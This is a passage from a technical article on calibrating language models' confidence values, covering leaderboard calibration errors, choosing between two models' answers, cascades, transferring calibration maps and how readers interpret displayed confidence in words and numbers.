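| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
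| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro have almost the same calibration error, but for different reasons. Gemini's error is only four points lower than it would be if the model had always been certain, while GPT-5 Pro's is 19 points lower. GPT-5 Pro's average confidence cannot have been much above 81%, but it got fewer questions right than Gemini.

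Models with the same accuracy are easier to compare. Two models on the late 2026 leaderboard were each right about 46.5% of the time, but one had a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. Constant certainty would give an error of about 54, so the first model must have stated lower confidence than the second. It may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that stated 66% for every answer would also have an error of about 20.

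Small differences on the leaderboard mean little, because the error calculation may leave out some answers. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy if both are calculated from the same answers. Han and colleagues, who used the same evaluation procedure, report an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8% for o1, a gap of 85 points, but an error of only 83.

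The way the questions were chosen also makes models look overconfident. Scale Labs accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 20 of them wrong. On a test made only of those 20 questions, its confidence would still be 0.8 but its accuracy would be 0. The effect is largest for the models used to screen the questions, but later models that make similar mistakes will also look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

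Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. The Wikipedia article cites an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

The figures therefore show that most models are far too confident on questions selected to be too hard for similar models, but not how well calibrated they are on everyday questions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that uses miscalibration on this exam as one of its six tests. Because an overconfident model's calibration error falls as it answers more questions correctly, this test partly measures accuracy.

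### Which of two answers to trust

Suppose two types of question, X and Y, are equally common. Model A's confidence is always 0.7, while model B's is 0.8 on X and 0.6 on Y.

| Type | A's confidence | A's accuracy | B's confidence | B's accuracy | More confident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | B |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | A |

Both models are calibrated, and each is right 70% of the time. Choosing the more confident model means using B on X and A on Y, which gives an accuracy of $(0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65$ and an average stated confidence of $(0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75$. This is less accurate than using either model alone, and the confidence is ten points too high. Choosing the *less* confident model would give an accuracy of 0.75.

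A is calibrated only on average across both types of question. B's confidence shows which type a question is, and thus whether A's true accuracy on it is 0.9 or 0.5. Anyone who compares the two values is using this information to select some of A's answers, and A is not calibrated on those answers alone.

What is needed is each model's accuracy given both scores. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores, let

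$$a_A(s,t) = P(\text{A is right} \mid S_A = s,\, S_B = t)$$

and define $a_B(s,t)$ in the same way for B. Let $d(s,t)$ be 1 if a rule chooses A for this pair of scores and 0 if it chooses B. The rule's accuracy is

$$E\big[d\,a_A + (1-d)\,a_B\big]$$

Each pair of scores contributes separately to this average, so the most accurate rule that uses only the two scores is to choose the model with the larger value for each pair. The confidence to report is $\max(a_A, a_B)$, which is calibrated because it equals the accuracy of the chosen answer for every pair of scores.

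In the example, the scores 0.7 and 0.8 on X give $a_A = 0.9$ and $a_B = 0.8$, so the rule chooses A. On Y, the scores 0.7 and 0.6 give $a_A = 0.5$ and $a_B = 0.6$, so it chooses B. Overall accuracy is 0.75, and the reported confidence is 0.9 on X and 0.6 on Y.

Fitting a calibration map only to the answers that the "more confident" rule selects would correctly lower the confidence of A's selected answers from 0.7 to 0.5. But the system would still choose the wrong model and be right only 65% of the time.

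Estimating accuracy for every pair of scores takes a lot of data. With ten bins for each model there are 100 combinations, and 250 labelled questions for each would mean 25,000 in total. A logistic regression needs far fewer. For model A, it could be

$$\ln\frac{a_A}{1-a_A} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{c_A}{1-c_A} + \beta_2 \ln\frac{c_B}{1-c_B}$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two confidence values. A second regression does the same for B. Both models must have answered the same labelled questions, because separate calibration sets reveal nothing about how one model's confidence relates to the other's accuracy.

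### What disagreement adds

Choosing between models only matters when their answers differ, and that disagreement is evidence about whether the answers are right. If a question has one right answer, two different answers can't both be right, so their chances of being right can't add up to more than 1. Confidence values of 0.7 and 0.8 are therefore too high in total once we know that the models disagree.

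Suppose that on type X the models make mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer. Both are right on 72% of questions, only A on 18%, only B on 8% and neither on 2%. They disagree on 28% of questions, and on those A is right 64% of the time ($0.18/0.28$) and B 29% of the time ($0.08/0.28$). When they agree, they are always right. In practice, agreement is weaker evidence because models often share mistakes.

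In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between models to catch errors that a model repeats in every sample. They calculate the average similarity among a model's sampled answers, and the average similarity between those answers and the answers of several models. They measure disagreement by subtracting the second average from the first.

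Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Its answers have an average similarity of 1, so a score based on its own samples shows no uncertainty. If the comparison covers five models, and this model and one other always answer "Sydney" while the other three always answer "Canberra", the average similarity across models is 0.4 and the disagreement score is 0.6.

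The researchers tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. Two samples from each model separated right from wrong answers better than ten samples from one model. Disagreement between models was most useful where a model's own samples agreed. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation between samples, wrong answers had significantly more disagreement between models than right ones. This disagreement was most informative for questions with a single correct answer. Like other uncertainty scores, it still needs a calibration map.

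### Cascades and routers

A cascade saves compute by running a small model first and passing the question to a larger model only if the small model's confidence is too low. The two models' confidence values are hard to compare in this setup, because the larger model receives only these low-confidence questions, which are not representative of the full set.

Suppose the small model has a confidence of 0.95 on 60% of questions and 0.5 on the rest, and is calibrated. The large model is right 90% of the time overall, with an accuracy of 98% on the first group and 78% on the second. If the system passes on the second group, its accuracy is

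$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.78 = 0.882$$

If the large model were also right 90% of the time on these questions, the expected figure would be 0.93. If the large model has a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, it is calibrated over all questions but overconfident by 12 percentage points on the ones it receives. Its calibration map should therefore be fitted on questions that the small model passed to it.

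The cascade may still be worthwhile. If the large model costs ten times as much per question as the small one, the cascade costs half as much as sending every question to the large model and loses only 1.8 points of accuracy.

A low confidence in the small model isn't by itself a good reason to pass a question on. Let $a_S(s)$ and $a_L(s)$ be the small and large models' accuracies on questions where the small model has score $s$. If $\lambda$ is the gain in accuracy that would justify the extra cost, the system should pass on the question when

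$$a_L(s) - a_S(s) > \lambda$$

For a group of very hard questions, the small model might be right 10% of the time and the large one 12%. Sending these questions to the large model gains two percentage points, compared with 28 for the group at 0.5 in the example. A simple confidence threshold would send the very hard questions first.

A router makes the choice before any model has answered, so it needs an estimate of each model's accuracy from the question alone. Ni and colleagues found that a model's internal state after reading a question helps predict whether it will answer correctly. These estimates were less accurate than those made after the answer, but they were available roughly 100 to 1,000 times sooner. For the router to choose well, the estimates must be calibrated within each kind of question it can distinguish, because an average over all questions could hide the same reversal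 as in the example with X and Y.

### Reusing a calibration map on another model

Replacing a model usually means collecting new labelled answers, unless the old calibration map still works. Ma and colleagues tested whether maps transfer between models by fitting them to one model's average token probability for the final answer and applying them to another model. The table shows the ECE when both models answered questions from the same dataset.

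| Tested on | No map | Isotonic, other model | Isotonic, same model | Temperature, other model | Temperature, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.056 | 0.824 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.064 | 0.304 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.062 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.295 | 0.131 |

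On GSM8K, Qwen's maps made Llama's confidence values much worse. Llama was right 82.4% of the time, and the reported ECE of 0.624 and Brier score of 0.534 are exactly what it would get if every answer had a confidence of 0.20. Llama's scores probably fell below nearly all of Qwen's, in a range where the map was based on a few Qwen answers that were mostly wrong.

Temperature scaling failed even more severely. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE was 0.824, which equals its accuracy and suggests that its confidence was close to 0 for almost every answer. On GSM8K, Qwen needed a temperature of 3.90 and Llama needed 1.82. This difference has a large effect because the probabilities cover the whole vocabulary. Suppose the logit of Llama's chosen token is 25 higher than those of 128,000 other tokens, which are all equal. The chosen token's probability is practically 1 before scaling, 0.88 at a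 temperature of 1.82 and only 0.005 at 3.90. Applying Llama's lower temperature to Qwen hardly changed Qwen's more extreme probabilities.

The better results on GSMHard are partly luck. Llama's raw confidence on those problems was so far above its accuracy that even lowering it far too much can reduce the error, which is probably how Qwen's temperature halved it. Testing on 40 labelled answers would easily have revealed the failures on GSM8K.

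Maps may transfer better between versions of the same model. Ni and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a companion, to use the internal state of Qwen3-8B to predict whether an answer is right. They trained the companion on answers saved while the main model learned to solve mathematics problems, along with the marks those answers received. The main model's own training didn't change.

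The researchers then trained companions on data up to one stage and tested them on the model from another. Across six such combinations, the ECE was between 0.092 and 0.119 and the AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893. A companion both trained on data up to the final stage and tested on that stage had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, so testing on a different stage made little difference. The small differences in ECE may be noise. Two of the five test sets had only 30 questions, with ten answers to each. Even if those 300 answers were independent, a perfectly calibrated score could have an ECE of up to about 0.07 with ten bins.

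Training the companion network on answers from many stages seems to have helped. A network of the same design trained only on the final model's answers had an ECE of 0.120 on mathematics. On factual questions, which neither network had trained on, its ECE was 0.176 and the companion's was 0.104, when both used training targets that took into account how often the model solved each question.

The companion also worked on versions of Qwen3-8B trained in two other ways. With one kind of training, it improved both ECE and AUROC at all three stages tested. With the other, it improved both at the first stage but less consistently later. Ni and colleagues suggest that the second kind changed the model's internal state more because it taught the model to reason about its confidence after each answer. A map may therefore no longer fit after an update, even when the models share an origin.

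## What makes a confidence value interpretable to the person reading it

A confidence value is interpretable if a reader can tell from it how far to trust an answer, without knowing how the system calculated the value. This requires six properties, and for each one the table gives an example that lacks only that property.

| Property | Example that lacks only this property |
|---|---|
| Bounded range | Calibrated log-odds, where an 80% chance of being right appears as 1.39 and the scale has no limits |
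| Higher means more reliable | A calibrated chance of error, where the same answer gets 0.2 |
| Stated outcome | An unlabelled 0.8, which could be the chance that the whole answer is right or the expected share of its claims that are true |
| Agreement with observed frequency | On every task, 0.9 for answers that are right 70% of the time and 0.6 for answers that are right 40% of the time |
| Same meaning across tasks | A 0.9 that is correct on average, but means 98% accuracy on trivia and 82% on physics |
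| Enough spread to guide a decision | A constant 0.7 on tasks where the model is right 70% of the time |

Calibrated confidence values match observed frequencies. They therefore lie between 0 and 1, as average outcomes do, and answers with higher values are more reliable on average. Testing calibration requires choosing an outcome to measure, which the developer may know but the reader may not. Per-task calibration gives a value the same meaning on every task tested, as long as the outcome is of the same kind, but pooled calibration does not. Neither kind of calibration guarantees that the values vary.

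A confidence value can look interpretable without matching how often the model is right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that models' average stated confidence on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

How much confidence values must vary to be useful depends on the decision. Suppose that checking an answer incurs a loss of 1 and always reveals any error, while an unnoticed error incurs a loss of 5. Checking is then worthwhile when confidence is below 0.8. If every answer has a calibrated confidence of 0.7, the reader should check them all, for a loss of 1 per answer. If half have 0.95 and half have 0.45, the reader can check only the second half, and the average loss falls to $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 5 = 0.625$. If the two halves instead had 0.75 and 0.65, the reader would still check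 every answer, because both values are below 0.8.

Confidence values often don't separate correct from incorrect answers well enough to meet strict limits on errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds that most AUROCs lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers.

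### LM-Polygraph's "directly interpretable probabilities"

The documentation for LM-Polygraph describes its normalised confidence values as "directly interpretable probabilities". The table compares two of the library's methods against the six properties.

| Property | Linear scaling | Isotonic map |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded range | Yes | Yes |
| Higher means more reliable | Only if the raw score ranks answers correctly | Yes, for answers like those in the calibration set |
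| Stated outcome | None | Average quality, if the display names the measure |
| Agreement with observed frequency | No | Approximately, for answers like those in the calibration set |
| Same meaning across tasks | No | Only if the tasks share an outcome and the map is calibrated on each |
| Enough spread | Has spread, but it may not reflect reliability | Depends on the raw score |

The description is wrong for linear scaling, which has no direct connection to output quality, as another page of LM-Polygraph's documentation notes. For the isotonic map, whether the description is right depends on how quality is measured. By default, the library uses accuracy for question answering, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. BLEU and ROUGE measure word overlap with a reference, so only the values for question answering are probabilities of being right. A confidence of 0.4 means an answer to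 a question is probably wrong, but for a translation it means an expected BLEU score of 0.4, which a good translation can easily get if its wording differs from the reference.

The default settings also replace the isotonic map with linear scaling if calibration fails. The reader would still see a number between 0 and 1, with nothing to indicate that its meaning had changed.

In their paper on the library, Vashurin and colleagues state more carefully that a confidence value should reflect the expected quality of the output as well as lie within a fixed range. A more accurate description of the isotonic values would be "expected quality, by a named measure, for answers like those in the calibration set".

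### How people read a displayed confidence

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied regular AI users in the United States through interviews, a survey and an experiment. The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, saw mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence. They all wanted this information but disagreed about what it meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

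Someone who reads "85%" as "already checked" has little reason to check the answer again, while someone who reads it as a probability should expect about one in seven such answers to be wrong.

In the survey of 1,000 people, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment or games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, while looking for more information online was among the most common.

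In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. The answer was either correct or incorrect. Some participants saw no indicator and others saw one of five kinds:

- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

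Participants rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was correct, and then rated it again. The effects of the indicators were small. Among people who saw some expression of confidence, the average rating for accuracy was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Initial trust was 0.13 standard deviations higher with a confidence label than with a percentage, but no indicator changed initial trust significantly compared with showing none.

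Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the kind of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression, while correctness made a difference of 1.94 standard deviations in trust. This is unsurprising, because a confidence value adds no information about an answer already known to be right or wrong. It could still affect trust in later answers, but one answer is not enough to judge whether the chatbot's confidence values are calibrated.

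Trust fell slightly more after high confidence (by 0.57 points) than after low confidence (by 0.41), perhaps because it started higher. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, since people react badly to confident errors. But lowering the values would make them miscalibrated. A better approach is to keep them accurate and require higher confidence before relying on an answer when an error would have serious consequences.

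The experiment measured impressions of a screenshot, and participants had no decision to make. In an earlier experiment, described in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people made repeated decisions and adopted an AI's predictions more often when they could see its confidence. Seeing a confidence above 80% significantly increased their trust. People may therefore use confidence values more when they have to act on them.

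### What readers infer from the text alone

Most chatbots display no confidence value, so readers have to judge how likely an answer is to be correct from the answer itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the models' own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now outdated. Model confidence was the renormalised probability of the chosen option for MMLU and a renormalised P(True) for trivia.

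Participants read each question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers. In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. The researchers then kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a system that chooses its wording based on its confidence.

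| Model | Source of the estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model confidence | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Model confidence | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | Readers, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | Model confidence | 0.141 | 0.781 |
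| | Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | Readers, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' confidence was a much better guide. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this, because the models had low confidence on an unusually large share of them. As a result, GPT-4o was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions, compared with 85% of a larger sample, and readers who expected its usual accuracy would have been too confident.

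Matching the wording to model confidence improved both ECE and AUROC for all three models. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Steyvers and colleagues used the same judgements to choose the cut-offs between the three phrases. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUROC 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them to spot errors. The AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". A reader's confidence in an answer therefore depends on the length of the surrounding text as well as on the displayed confidence value.

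Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Matched wording improved their estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. Confidence values are more useful when the reader can look up the answer or ask an expert.

### Words and numbers

People disagree about how much confidence words such as "likely" express. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested a US intelligence standard that gives each phrase a range of probabilities, such as 5% to 20% for "very unlikely". They asked 924 people to read sentences from intelligence reports and give the range they thought the writers meant.

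Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between each person's range and the official one by the total span of both. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, and the official range was 5% to 20%, the overlap would be 10 points out of 19, or 53%. The average was only 32% when people saw the words alone, and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions, or a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, brought no clear improvement. In an earlier study they cite, participants opened such a table only about one time in eight.

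According to *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019), the numbers one person gives for "likely" and "unlikely" usually don't add up to 100%. "Unlikely to be right" and "likely to be wrong" may therefore convey different probabilities. Statisticians' interpretations in the study also varied widely.

Language models assign somewhat different numbers to these phrases than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 models assigned to 11 phrases with averages from 20 studies of people. The order of the phrases was the same, but the models gave most of them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People's readings of this word tend to cluster near 0% and 50%.

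Yeh and colleagues therefore represent a phrase by a distribution of the probabilities that readers might infer. The spread matters even if the average is right. Suppose answers marked "probably" are right 70% of the time, but half the readers take the word to mean 50% and half take it to mean 90%. The average reading is calibrated, yet each reader is off by 20 points. In general, if the average reading $\bar{r}$ equals the accuracy, the readers' average Brier score is

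$$\bar{r}(1-\bar{r}) + \text{Var}(r)$$

Here the sum is $0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25$, no better than assuming a 50% chance for every answer. These distributions come from language models' judgements, so the results of Petridis and colleagues suggest checking them with people before using them to choose phrases.

Numbers are more precise than words, but models don't always use them accurately. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale. Training can change this. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a model trained to predict its confidence as a number reflected its uncertainty slightly better than models trained to use words, scoring 0.81 on PopQA compared with 0.78. A system with a calibration map can avoid the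 problem by displaying the map's output instead of asking the model for a number.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. It therefore makes sense to show both, for example "probably correct (about 80%)".

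### What to show with a confidence value

A displayed confidence value should come with the outcome it predicts, the tasks and model version used to fit its calibration map, a margin of error, and a warning when the question falls outside the tested tasks.

A full label could read: "80% chance that the final answer is correct. In tests of this model version on general-knowledge questions, 80 of 100 answers with similar scores were correct. Margin of error: 8 points." The words "that the final answer is correct" should appear next to the number, because few readers may open a separate explanation. With a margin this wide, displaying 81.37% would suggest precision that the data don't support.

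The margin of error applies to the average accuracy of answers with similar scores, not to the chance that an individual answer is right. It also does not cover errors that arise when the map from scores to confidence values is used on a new task.

Detecting unfamiliar questions requires a separate check. Vashurin and colleagues describe density-based scores, which measure how far an input lies from a set of familiar examples. For this purpose, the familiar examples can be the calibration questions. One converts each question into a list of numbers $h$ that represents its meaning, calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these lists, and measures the distance of a new question:

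$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

If only 1% of held-out questions from the tested tasks lie beyond the cut-off distance, about one familiar question in a hundred will trigger a false warning. For questions beyond the cut-off, the system should display "not tested on this kind of question" instead of a low confidence. A value of 0.2 would imply that such answers are usually wrong, but an unfamiliar question may be easy. Most density-based scores also ranked answers poorly in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, so they are better suited to triggering a warning than to estimating confidence.

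This check can miss questions that look familiar but are harder. GSMHard problems, for example, resemble those in GSM8K, so the distance might barely change even though models make many more mistakes on GSMHard. Developers also need to grade a sample of answers from actual use and compare the accuracy with the displayed confidence.
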